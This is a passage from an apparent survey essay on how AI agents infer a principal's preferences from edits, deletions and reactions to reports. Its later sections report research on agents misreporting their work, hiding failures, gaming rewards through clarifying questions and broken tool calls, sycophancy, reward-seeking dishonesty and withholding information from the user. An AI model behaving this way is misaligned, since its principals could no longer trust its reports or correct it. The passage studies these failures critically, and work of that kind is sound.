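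The balance equation is least convincing when an edit only removes text. An owner who doesn't care whether an advert includes a paragraph about the wood will still cut one far more often than she adds one, because cutting takes a second and writing takes ten minutes. The equation assumes she is equally likely to do either, so an agent that relies on it will wrongly conclude that she likes short adverts.

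A model that copies a principal's revisions may not learn everything she wants if she fixes only part of what bothers her. Misra and colleagues prove that a round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the agent's output and the ideal. The model may never close the rest, however many edits it sees. If γ is 0.2, up to four fifths of the gap could remain.

Partial editing is less of a problem for the second reading, because a half-fixed advert is still better than the original. But DPO needs the balance equation to hold and a log that covers the kinds of text the agent will later have to choose between. The cost method doesn't need the balance equation, but it needs an original model that sometimes writes close to the ideal and a cost that follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It also treats a small edit as a sign of a good draft, when the principal may have been in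 a hurry.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write summaries and emails. A second language model played the user and edited the drafts to suit a hidden list of preferences. The thorough user applied every preference, while the partial user applied a random few each time. After training on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, each model wrote 200 new drafts for the thorough user. The table gives the average edit distance per draft, divided by the draft's length, so lower is better.

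| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor in training | Summaries, partial editor in training | Emails, thorough editor in training | Emails, partial editor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Revision as model answer | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Revision as preferred (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
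| Choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, copying revisions improved summaries a lot when the training edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial. DPO did better than copying on partial edits, but on summaries with thorough edits it did worse than no training.

The last two rows are ensembles. One adds the first two training formulas together. The other keeps the three trained models separate and, as edited drafts come back, increasingly uses the model whose drafts have needed the fewest changes. Neither ensemble was best in every setting, but both avoided the worst failures. In their worst settings, the ensemble that chooses among models fell 0.159 behind the best method, and the one that combines training formulas fell 0.161 behind. Misra and colleagues did not run the cost method because it was hard to implement.

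### Putting the preference into words

All these methods change what a model writes without producing an explanation of the edits. The furniture maker's agent might keep writing "made to order" after she had hired two more joiners and could deliver in a week. An explicit explanation is easier to check and to withdraw. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had already tried to get one by asking a language model to describe the preference behind each edit.

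In a test called PRELUDE, an agent writes 200 drafts one after another, a user edits them, and the agent's score is the total edit distance. The agent summarises documents from five sources in one task and writes emails from four kinds of notes in the other. The user wants something different for each source, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles, but the agent doesn't know which source a document comes from.

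In each round, the CIPHER algorithm retrieves up to five of the most similar past documents. It uses a language model to merge the preferences inferred from them into a single description, then writes a new draft to fit. If the user edits the draft substantially, CIPHER uses the language model to infer the preference that best explains the change, and stores it. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used, as if the user had confirmed it.

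GPT-4 simulated the user by first judging whether the draft met the hidden preference and editing it only if it did not. Gao and colleagues added the judging step because GPT-4 changed every draft when they asked it simply to edit, even drafts that already met the preference.

CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% on summaries, from 48,269 to 32,974, and by 73% on emails, from 31,103 to 8,391. With an agent that knew the true preferences, the totals were only 6,573 and 1,851. Two simpler methods inferred a single preference for all documents, and on summaries both did worse than an agent that learned nothing. An agent in the workshop would make the same mistake if it applied "made to order" to every product, including chairs already in stock.

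Lower edit costs did not always come with better explanations. Gao and colleagues checked how often each inferred description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other sources. On emails, the version of CIPHER with the lowest edit cost passed this check 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The version with the highest edit cost passed 49% of the time. The results varied a lot between runs, so the difference between versions could be due to chance, but an agent can save its principal some editing without understanding her very well.

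Later work found more problems with the test. *PREDICT* (2024) pointed out that the yes-or-no step is ambiguous when a draft meets only some of the user's preferences, and that some of the hidden preferences, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), the same research group gave agents varying shares of the true preferences. They found that edit distance had a correlation of only −0.43 with how accurate an agent's preferences were, partly because a model can write quite different texts from the same preferences. They also found that the agent's draft influences what the user writes next, so some of what looks like the user's style comes from the agent.

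Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore replaced edits with independent writing. In their benchmark, PLUME, the user and the agent do the task separately, and the agent learns from the difference. Their method, PROSE, writes a text from its current description of the user, compares it with what the user wrote, and revises the description until the two texts match or it runs out of attempts. It then drops any part of the description that the user's earlier texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER on PLUME. But it learns from texts the user has written herself, and the furniture maker hired an agent to avoid writing her own adverts.

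In all of these experiments, a language model played the main user. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both GPT-4o and people as users, and kept 30 of the people in the analysis. The simulated user needed fewer edits after a single round of learning. Among the people, only one of the two learning methods led to any improvement between the first draft and the last. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to attribute this improvement to the method, because the people who tested it seemed tired and mostly cut out sentences.

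Participants also rated how well each draft suited its audience, and these ratings had a correlation of only −0.32 with edit distance. GPT-4o's written explanations also lacked detail. It correctly noted that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but it didn't record the length before or after the edit, and its next summaries were no shorter. It seldom said which parts a user had removed or suggested why. The group of participants was small. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a current one might well write better explanations, but that would not make edit distance a better measure of what people think of a draft.

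### Which edits an agent could have predicted

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) measures how well current models can anticipate edits. Its benchmark uses real conversations in which someone asked a chatbot for a text or a program and then asked for changes. A model sees the conversation up to the request for changes and makes five guesses at that request. A second model judges whether any one guess includes everything the user asked for.

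The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, guessed the request correctly in 47% of 1,136 cases, and the weakest did so in 10%. Guessing the same five popular requests for every conversation scored 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 57% when a reader could infer everything in the request from the conversation, as with "make it shorter". Its score fell to 18% when the request introduced a new fact, aim or limit. In one of these cases, a user had the chatbot polish an email asking for a training session, then asked it to add that the session could take place in the team's regular Monday meeting, which nobody had mentioned.

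Hidden constraints are in the same category as the Monday meeting. An edit the agent could have predicted mostly confirms what it already had reason to think. An edit that surprises it is more likely to reflect something it can't see, such as a backlog in the workshop. Kikuta's models had only one conversation to work from, and an agent with a year of the owner's edits should predict more of them.

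Kikuta also trained a small model to predict which guesses were likely to be right, so that a chatbot could show only those. At a fairly strict setting, this raised the success rate of the guesses shown by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on which model made them. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate rose from 47% to 62%, but users would see guesses 72% less often, and the chatbot would withhold nearly two thirds of the correct ones.

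### What a deletion leaves open

With a deletion, there is no new text to compare with the old. The agent knows that its principal did not want the thing where it was. If the owner deletes a bench advert, there are at least five possible explanations:

- It was wrong. It said oak, and the benches are pine.
- It was unneeded. The workshop already had all the orders it could fill.
- It was too costly to review. It came in a batch of 60 and she had no time to read them.
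- It was forbidden. She had promised a local shop that only the shop would advertise her benches.
- It was superseded. She had a newer version.

These explanations call for different behaviour. The agent should correct a wrong advert, hold back an unneeded one until orders fall, and send fewer adverts at a time if she can't keep up. If the advert was forbidden, the agent should never run anything like it again. If it was superseded, the agent needn't change anything. For each pair of explanations, the table gives another observation that would help to tell them apart.

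| Explanations | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|
| Wrong or unneeded | If it was wrong, she will keep a corrected version. |
| Wrong or too costly to review | If it was too costly to review, she probably deleted it without opening it. |
| Wrong or forbidden | If it was forbidden, she will also delete accurate adverts that make the same offer. |
| Wrong or superseded | If it was superseded, the newer version will repeat the claims in the old one. |
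| Unneeded or too costly to review | If it was too costly to review, she will keep a single short advert for benches. |
| Unneeded or forbidden | If it was unneeded, she will accept a bench advert once orders fall. |
| Unneeded or superseded | If it was superseded, she will be running another bench advert. |
| Too costly to review or forbidden | If it was forbidden, she will delete even a one-line version. |
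| Too costly to review or superseded | If it was superseded, she will keep the replacement even if it is just as long. |
| Forbidden or superseded | If it was forbidden, any replacement will leave benches out. |

The agent may already have some of these observations in its records, such as whether she opened the advert or has a newer one running. For others, it has to try something and watch what she does. That is risky when one explanation is a prohibition, because publishing a second bench advert to see what happens could break her promise to the shop. The agent can show her a draft or ask her instead.

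More than one explanation can be true at once, and the most informative observation may not come for months. To learn whether she will accept a bench advert when orders are low, an agent has to wait for orders to drop.

### How much agent-written code people keep

Software developers produce unusually good records of edits and deletions, because their tools save successive versions of every file. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which people worked with coding agents, from more than 700 public projects. All the participants had chosen to use a tool that logs such sessions. The researchers replayed each change the agents made, tagged every line an agent wrote, and checked which lines reached the commit, the version the developer saved to the project's history.

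In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into commits. The agents themselves overwrote 8.1% before the commit, often because the user had told them to redo something. People deleted 29.8%, which includes any agent-written line that the developer left out of the commit. The remainder, just under 3%, is roughly the share that people rewrote by hand. The figures exclude sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, and those in which Baumann and colleagues could not tell which session a commit came from.

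Some deleted code might have moved to another file or come back in a different form rather than been rejected. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 the code did not reappear, in 4 it came back with few changes, and in the other 4 the committed code bore some resemblance to it. So most of these deletions did remove the agent's work, but the check doesn't show which of the other four explanations applies.

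Baumann and colleagues sorted users' written objections into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work, as in "actually the API uses POST". In a rejection, she refuses or undoes the work without saying what to do instead. In a failure report, she says the result doesn't work. A failure report is evidence for the first explanation in the list above, that the work was wrong. A correction often includes the missing fact or limit explicitly. The agent learns little more from a rejection than from a silent deletion.

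In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3%. A language model classified the messages. In a test, it agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time, but on the kind of pushback only 67% of the time. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the counts for each kind.

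A higher survival rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents wrote better code. Agents' code survived 65.0% of the time in sessions where they wrote more than 99% of what the developer committed, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people wrote a larger share. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents may have done better work or people may have looked less closely.

Their security results fit the second explanation better. An automatic scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, and 0.15 in collaborative ones. But users pushed back about as often in both, so they had not stopped paying attention. They may have been checking whether the program worked without reading the code.

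The survival rate was 44.3% in the first version of the data, from April 2026. Agents probably improved between versions, but the rise in the survival rate does not measure their progress, because the number of projects more than tripled and the mix of agents changed.

### Survival as a training signal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used survival to train a critic, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether it succeeded. Their data came from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided the records into segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared itself finished. For a segment s:

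survival(s) = lines from s in the final merged code ÷ all lines that s added or changed

Both counts cover only the commits that Wang and colleagues could trace to that segment. They left a segment unlabelled when the evidence was unclear, so only 4% of about 152,000 segments had a survival score. For the other 96%, the critic learned from 24 features that another language model had marked in the record, such as whether the agent skipped its tests or the user sounded frustrated.

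Some of these features describe what the user did next. When she asked the agent to remove or undo something, the chance of success was 13 percentage points lower than when she didn't, which is unsurprising because the request itself is a reason for code to be deleted. Corrections lowered the chance by only 3 points, and complaints made almost no difference. Neither effect was statistically clear, so a principal who complains about a piece of work may still keep it.

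An alternative to survival is whether the project accepted the agent's work by merging its pull request. More segments had this label (6%), but the critic trained on it did worse. Wang and colleagues measured how likely each critic was to rank a random success above a random failure, where guessing scores 0.5. The survival critic scored 0.69 and the merge critic scored 0.58.

They give three reasons. One pull request can contain work from several segments, and a merge gives all of them the same label, even those whose code someone later threw away. A merge is also all or nothing, while survival can show that half the code was useful. They also suspect that merging depends more on things outside the agent's control, such as whether a reviewer was free.

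The survival critic's lead is less secure than the two scores suggest, because each critic was tested on predicting its own signal. The lead also depended on how Wang and colleagues used survival. Their best critic counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived. When they required only half the code to survive, the score fell to 0.54. Without the 24 extra features, the survival and merge critics scored almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64.

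A separate experiment gives better evidence that survival is a useful signal. Wang and colleagues trained a coding model on segments whose code had survived in full, and its success rate on a standard set of programming problems rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Training on the same number of random segments did not improve the rate. Wang and colleagues still treat survival as a noisy training signal and do not equate it with correctness.

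### When the principal changes nothing

CIPHER treats few or no edits as approval of the draft. This does little harm in PRELUDE, where the simulated user checks every draft. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that even there, an unedited draft could match 65% of the user's preferences or all of them. Real principals also leave drafts alone because they haven't read them, because fixing the fault isn't worth the trouble, or because they have given up on the agent and done the job themselves.

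An unchanged draft is weaker evidence of quality when the owner may not have read it. Suppose that when she reads a draft, she leaves a good one unchanged 95% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. The agent starts out thinking that its draft is equally likely to be good or bad. By Bayes' rule, if she reads every draft, an unchanged one has a 76% probability of being good. If she reads only one in five, the probability is 54%, because she leaves unread drafts unchanged whatever their quality.

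An edit remains strong evidence even when she reads few of the drafts. She is 14 times as likely to change a bad draft as a good one, whether she reads every draft or one in five, because any edit shows that she read that draft. An agent with a busy principal should therefore learn a lot from her rare edits and very little from the long runs of silence between them. CIPHER does nearly the reverse when it stores a description after each silence. It may then use that description for the next similar document and treat a second silence as further confirmation.

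Researchers who study edits also have to interpret the absence of edits. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who made no changes to the first summary, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. The assumption is plausible because the first summary was not yet personalised, but some of the 16 may have thought it was fine. Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with looser rules and reached much the same conclusions.

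A developer who abandons an agent's work entirely may leave no record of rejecting it, because she never commits the work and the session may never enter SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if abandoned sessions made up 30% of the total and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 out of 100 to 51.

An agent can learn more from what the principal does with the work afterwards than from the absence of an edit. If the owner opens an advert, spends two minutes on it and publishes it unchanged, she has probably approved it. If the advert sits unopened in a folder for a month, the agent has learned almost nothing about its quality.

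## What reactions to performance reports reveal

Once an advert has run, the principal can no longer edit it, but she can react to its results. The furniture maker's agent sends her a weekly report, and she may thank it, ask about a figure, complain, or not reply.

The agent can learn things from her replies that it can't learn from her edits. If the report lists clicks, orders, revenue and late deliveries, and every week she asks only about late deliveries, then they matter to her, though her instruction never mentioned them. A reply can also show what she expected, since she might respond to the same figure with "only 30 orders?" or "30 already!" And it can show that she doesn't want a result that her instruction counts as good. For example, the agent couldn't have learned from her edits to the wording of an advert that 52 orders in a week was too many.

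Psychologists call this kind of inference reverse appraisal. People compare an outcome with what they wanted and expected, and the comparison produces an emotion. An observer who sees the outcome and the emotion can reason backwards to the wants and expectations. Ong, Zaki and Goodman, in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write the inference as

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σₑ P(x | e) × P(e | b, d, o)

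Here b is what the person believed, d is what she desired, o is the outcome and x is what she expressed. The observer can't see her emotion, e, so the formula sums over its possible values. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether people reason this way in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*. In one experiment, participants read about a woman who put white powder in a colleague's coffee, saw the colleague live or die, and reacted, for example with surprise. They then judged whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether she had meant any harm. A Bayesian model closely matched their judgements. Across the experiments, participants could always work out what the person had wanted. When the person had watched the outcome without causing it, participants' success in working out the person's beliefs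 depended on whether they saw a reaction only to the actual outcome or also to the expected one.

An agent that has seen only one reply to one report can tell that 52 orders displeased the owner more easily than it can tell what number she wanted. Replies to several reports narrow that number down. If she was pleased at 30 orders, said nothing at 38 and objected at 52, extra orders probably became unwelcome between 38 and 52.

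### "Please pause"

By the record week, the agent had moved its budget from benches to other products, so an owner who merely disliked benches should have been glad of the record orders for tables and chairs. This makes "please pause" more informative than the deletion, which left a capacity limit and a dislike of the bench line equally likely, at 0.42 each. Suppose the chance of "please pause" is 0.5 for an owner at capacity and 0.05 for one who dislikes benches or wants unlimited growth. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a capacity limit to 0.88, and lowers that of a dislike of benches to 0.09 and that of unlimited growth to 0.03.

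The figure of 0.88 is too high because a capacity limit is the only explanation on the agent's list that would make an owner regret a record week. A principal who dislikes success on the measure she chose probably has a limit or a second objective, but her reply alone isn't enough to tell which. The owner may have plenty of joiners but want to finish every table herself, or she may care about profit and know that the orders came from a discount that left her with none.

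Her objection may have nothing to do with her goals. If she doesn't believe the figures, she will probably ask where they came from or check them against her own books. If she is having a bad day, her other messages will be short too, and she may not repeat the objection next week. Or she may be reacting to a customer who rang to shout about a late wardrobe an hour before the report arrived.

### What the principal believes happened

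The owner reacts to what she thinks happened, and she may be wrong. In an early experiment on training by human feedback, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner should treat feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believes she saw. The learner would then correctly take her approval as evidence that she likes grasping.

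They describe events by features, such as the number of orders and the number of late deliveries. The true value of a course of events ξ, and the person's reaction to an observation o, such as a report, are:

value(ξ) = Σ (amount of each feature in ξ) × (how much she likes it)

reaction(o) = Σ (amount of each feature she believes in after seeing o) × (how much she likes it)

Her likes are the same in both formulas, so a learner that knows her beliefs can use her reactions to estimate them.

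Suppose an owner values each order at 1 point and each late delivery at −5. The agent reports 52 orders but leaves out that 12 deliveries were late. She assumes none were and reacts as if the week was worth 52, when it was worth 52 − 60 = −8. If the agent treats her pleasure as a reaction to what happened, it will conclude that she doesn't mind late deliveries, but if it treats her pleasure as a reaction to what she believed, it will conclude only that she likes orders.

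That agent still doesn't know how she feels about lateness, and it never will if every report omits it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs, over everything she observes, cover the combinations of features that can occur. In this example, one more report is enough. If the agent reports 40 orders and 4 late deliveries and she reacts as if the week were worth 20, the only values that fit both reactions are 1 per order and −5 per late delivery.

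The proof assumes that the learner knows which features the person thinks in and what she believes after each observation, and that her reaction is an exact number. Lang and Forré accept that nobody will have all this, but they show that a less exact model of her beliefs is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and reactions that the true model can. They suggest building one from a large AI model but haven't tested the idea. The furniture maker's agent knows what it told her in its reports, but not what she heard on the telephone.

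### When the agent writes the report

An agent that writes its own performance reports partly determines the evidence it gets from the principal's replies. If a report is false, the principal is responding to events that didn't happen, and current agents often write misleading reports.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models files to review, for instance to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. They compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often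 as agents that had opened every file. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which now have newer versions.

Reports can also mislead by what they select. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 of the real coding sessions in SWE-chat. The agent's final message referred to about one in eleven of its actions, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. Any summary leaves most things out, but these messages were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction. The further the agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its message resembled that plan, relative to how closely it resembled the agent's actions.

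Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also wanted to count false claims, but the language model they used as a judge accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a human reader accepted 36. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often reports are false.

If a report makes results look closer to the plan than they were, the agent could misread the owner's reaction. Suppose the workshop's agent plans for 40 orders, gets 52, and writes a report that reads as though the week went to plan. The owner replies "good", and the agent records that she is happy with 52, although the report suggested there were about 40.

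The format of a report may make this worse. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents broken tools and missing files, and checked whether they reported the failure. When the agents couldn't open a file, the share of answers that didn't report it ranged from 27.5% for one model to 97.5% for another. These models are old now, but strict output formats made concealment much more frequent, which is relevant to any agent that fills in a weekly form. If the form has a box for "orders this week" but nowhere to say "I couldn't read the order system", the agent may guess the number.

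The agent or its designer should therefore take the figures directly from the order system where possible, and should store each reply with the report she had read and the log it was based on.

### Withholding information to learn a preference

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found that an assistant sometimes has reason to hide information from its principal even when it wants what she wants. They studied assistance games in which the principal and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. By their definition, the assistant interferes with her observations if it takes an action that gives her less information than another action with otherwise the same effects.

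In one example, a person chooses between two machines on a shared computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about which company made the ordinary ones. Today both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would show only the slight preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine. Her choice then shows her stronger preference, which the assistant can use later when picking a machine for her. An advertising agent could do the same by falsely telling the owner that one of two equally prompt plans would mean slower deliveries, and seeing which she picked.

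The result requires the person to act naively. When her choice has no effect on what happens next, apart from what the assistant sees, she takes whatever is best for her at that moment rather than a worse option that would send a signal. She could use a code, picking the first machine if she prefers graphics processors and the second if she doesn't, but only if she and the assistant had already settled on it. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of strategies involves either a person who isn't naive or an assistant that interferes. This holds even if the assistant has no private information, and even if it can send her messages, because it needs information that only she has.

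If the person and the assistant can message each other freely, the assistant no longer needs to interfere with what she sees. There is then always an optimal pair of strategies in which she takes what she sees at face value and the assistant hides nothing.

This theorem assumes that sending messages takes no time or effort, so it may not apply to the furniture maker, even though she can write to her agent. Emmons and colleagues note that asking a person about every decision would be cumbersome. Interference also does harm that their model leaves out. In the model, a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form beliefs that are right on average, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". The furniture maker doesn't know her agent's strategy, so she would believe something false about her deliveries. If she found out, she would have good reason to distrust every later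 report.

Leaving out information can also help a principal. In another example from the same paper, a person chooses between two settings for a command. One setting is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so she expects it to be worth 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that the better setting is worth only 1. A short weekly report may help the owner in a similar way, but it also limits what her reply can reveal.

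### Reactions to AI systems in use

Few experiments directly study how principals react to business performance reports. Most of the evidence from deployed systems comes from programmers, whose messages to a coding assistant often include a reaction to its last piece of work.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study at Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) looked for satisfaction and frustration in the messages of 372 developers. About 7% of the messages had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. The developers clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns, so tone gave a signal over 13 times as often. The language model that classified the messages agreed with human labels 75% of the time overall and 85% on the negative ones. It initially mistook pasted error logs for anger, so the researchers added a step to separate the logs from what the developer wrote.

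Developers with a more negative tone were slightly less likely to be using the assistant in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15). Nam and colleagues caution that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased by a wrong one, and that tone also depends on personality and stress. An agent that works for one person can partly adjust for this by comparing each message with how that person usually writes.

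A user's follow-up message may not be feedback on the previous response. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a method for adapting a chatbot to a user from her past conversations, assumes that when a message contains feedback, the response after it will on average suit her better than the one before. It warns that other follow-ups only continue the task, and that users change their goals.

If a message is a judgement of the agent's response, the agent has to work out which part the judgement applies to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its earlier answer before and after reading the user's reply. In the paper's example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains "I said YES or NO only". The complaint should make the extra words less likely but not the YES. The same comparison might show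 which line of a weekly report the owner objected to, though a reply like "please pause" contains very little information about that.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) assessed separately whether users' feedback was positive or negative and whether it was fair. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Few were positive because engineers who got what they wanted usually went straight on to the next task. Pushback was more common in SWE-chat, which used a different counting method. The model labelled 98.9% of users' evaluations reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the negative ones as unfair blame.

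Under the labelling rules, a rejection counts as unreasonable if the assistant followed its instructions correctly, as it did in the "please pause" case. The Qwen Team suggests that developers can give such cases less weight in training or leave them out. Leaving them out would discard some of the reactions most likely to point to a hidden constraint. The judge saw only the conversation, which might not include a good reason for a complaint that seemed unfair. Few cases would be affected in coding, where 56.6% of complaints concerned faulty execution and only 6.3% concerned an assistant doing more than the user wanted.

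The reactions were useful for training. The most successful method trained the model to avoid the kind of work that had drawn complaints and produce more of the kind that had drawn approval. The resulting model solved 59.8% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same conversations without regard to the reactions.

### Learning what earns a good reaction

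A system trained on people's reactions may learn to please them without learning what they want. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, and can release a retrained version every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

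Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A principal would find this hard to distinguish from legitimate questions, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken calls. Cursor began counting those examples as failures.

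Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they notice when their work isn't done. That is true of faults users can see, but it offers less protection when the fault is one that users like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT whose training included a new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says in *Expanding on sycophancy* that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

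*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes this problem in firms where a worker's pay depends on his supervisor's opinion of his performance. The firm pays him this way to make him work hard, but it also gives him a reason to tell the supervisor what she already thinks. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep honest advice. Training an AI agent on its principal's approval can create the same incentive to agree.

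Suppose the owner objects to a report of 52 orders and thanks the agent for a report of 38. One agent concludes that she wants fewer orders, so it cuts the advertising. Another concludes that she wants to see the number 38 in the report, and writes 38 however many orders there were. She thanks both agents every week until she counts the orders herself and finds that the second agent's reports are false.

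*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell reward-seeking models from well-meaning ones. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. The two kinds of model behave identically while the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

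Researchers tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's rates were 87% and 9%. On this task, more training on rewards made the model's honesty depend far more on whether it thought honesty would score well. The run included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

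An owner can use the same idea without retraining anything. She can compare the agent's report with her delivery book for a week when the truth and a pleasing report differ, such as one in which the van broke down and 12 deliveries were late. The comparison is less reliable if the agent can tell that she is testing it. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues used documents. When they stated the grader's preference openly, models sometimes recognised a trap and chose the answer that would make them look well behaved.

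## Telling a hidden constraint from a preference

The agent suspects that the furniture maker has a capacity limit and isn't merely tired of benches. As long as nothing changes, the agent should leave benches alone either way. But a preference usually persists when circumstances change, whereas a constraint may be lifted or tightened, or she may pay to get round it. If she dislikes benches, the agent should drop them for good. If she is at capacity, it should bring them back once the workshop has caught up, hold back further if a joiner falls ill, and perhaps suggest that another workshop build some of them.

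### A limit that looks like a distaste

Suppose the owner chooses to take x orders each week, which earn her 110x − x² pounds because each extra order is harder to win than the last. With unlimited capacity she would take 55, but she can fill only 40, so she takes 40. More generally, she maximises a reward r subject to c ≤ b, where c is how much of a resource she uses and b is how much she has.

A second owner has an enormous workshop but dislikes each order as much as losing £30. She maximises 110x − x² − 30x, which also peaks at 40 orders. Her problem has the form r − λc, with λ = 30. An observer who sees both owners take 40 orders a week cannot tell which one has the limit.

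The two match because at 40 orders the first owner's profit is still rising by about £30 per extra order, so a nuisance of £30 per order is just enough to stop the second owner there too. Economists call λ the shadow price of the constraint. It is the extra profit per order the first owner would make if her limit rose slightly, and so roughly what she would pay another workshop to fill one order for her. When returns diminish, as they do here, some λ will always reproduce a limited owner's choice.

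The shadow price of a limit, λ, changes with circumstances, while the second owner's distaste stays at £30. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) bases its method partly on complementary slackness, a standard rule of constrained optimisation under which λ can be above zero only when the person is at the limit. The table shows how many orders each owner takes as conditions change.

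| Conditions | Profit from x orders | Owner who can fill 40 | Owner who minds each order by £30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | 110x − x² | 40 | 40 |
| Strong demand | 130x − x² | 40 | 50 |
| Weak demand | 60x − x² | 30 | 15 |
| Ordinary demand, room for 10 more orders | 110x − x² | 50 | 40 |

An agent that had seen only ordinary weeks would mispredict unusual ones if it picked the wrong explanation. The overlap between constraints and preferences also affects the algorithms used to infer them. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that, for certain kinds of constraint, learning one from a single task reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

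### Inferring which options were closed

In constraint inference, the agent looks for options on its list that the principal could not take, and removes them. The clue is an attractive option that she never chooses.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the noisily rational model to this task. For a course of action ξ with reward R(ξ), and a set of constraints C:

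P(ξ | C) = exp(β × R(ξ)) ÷ Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 otherwise

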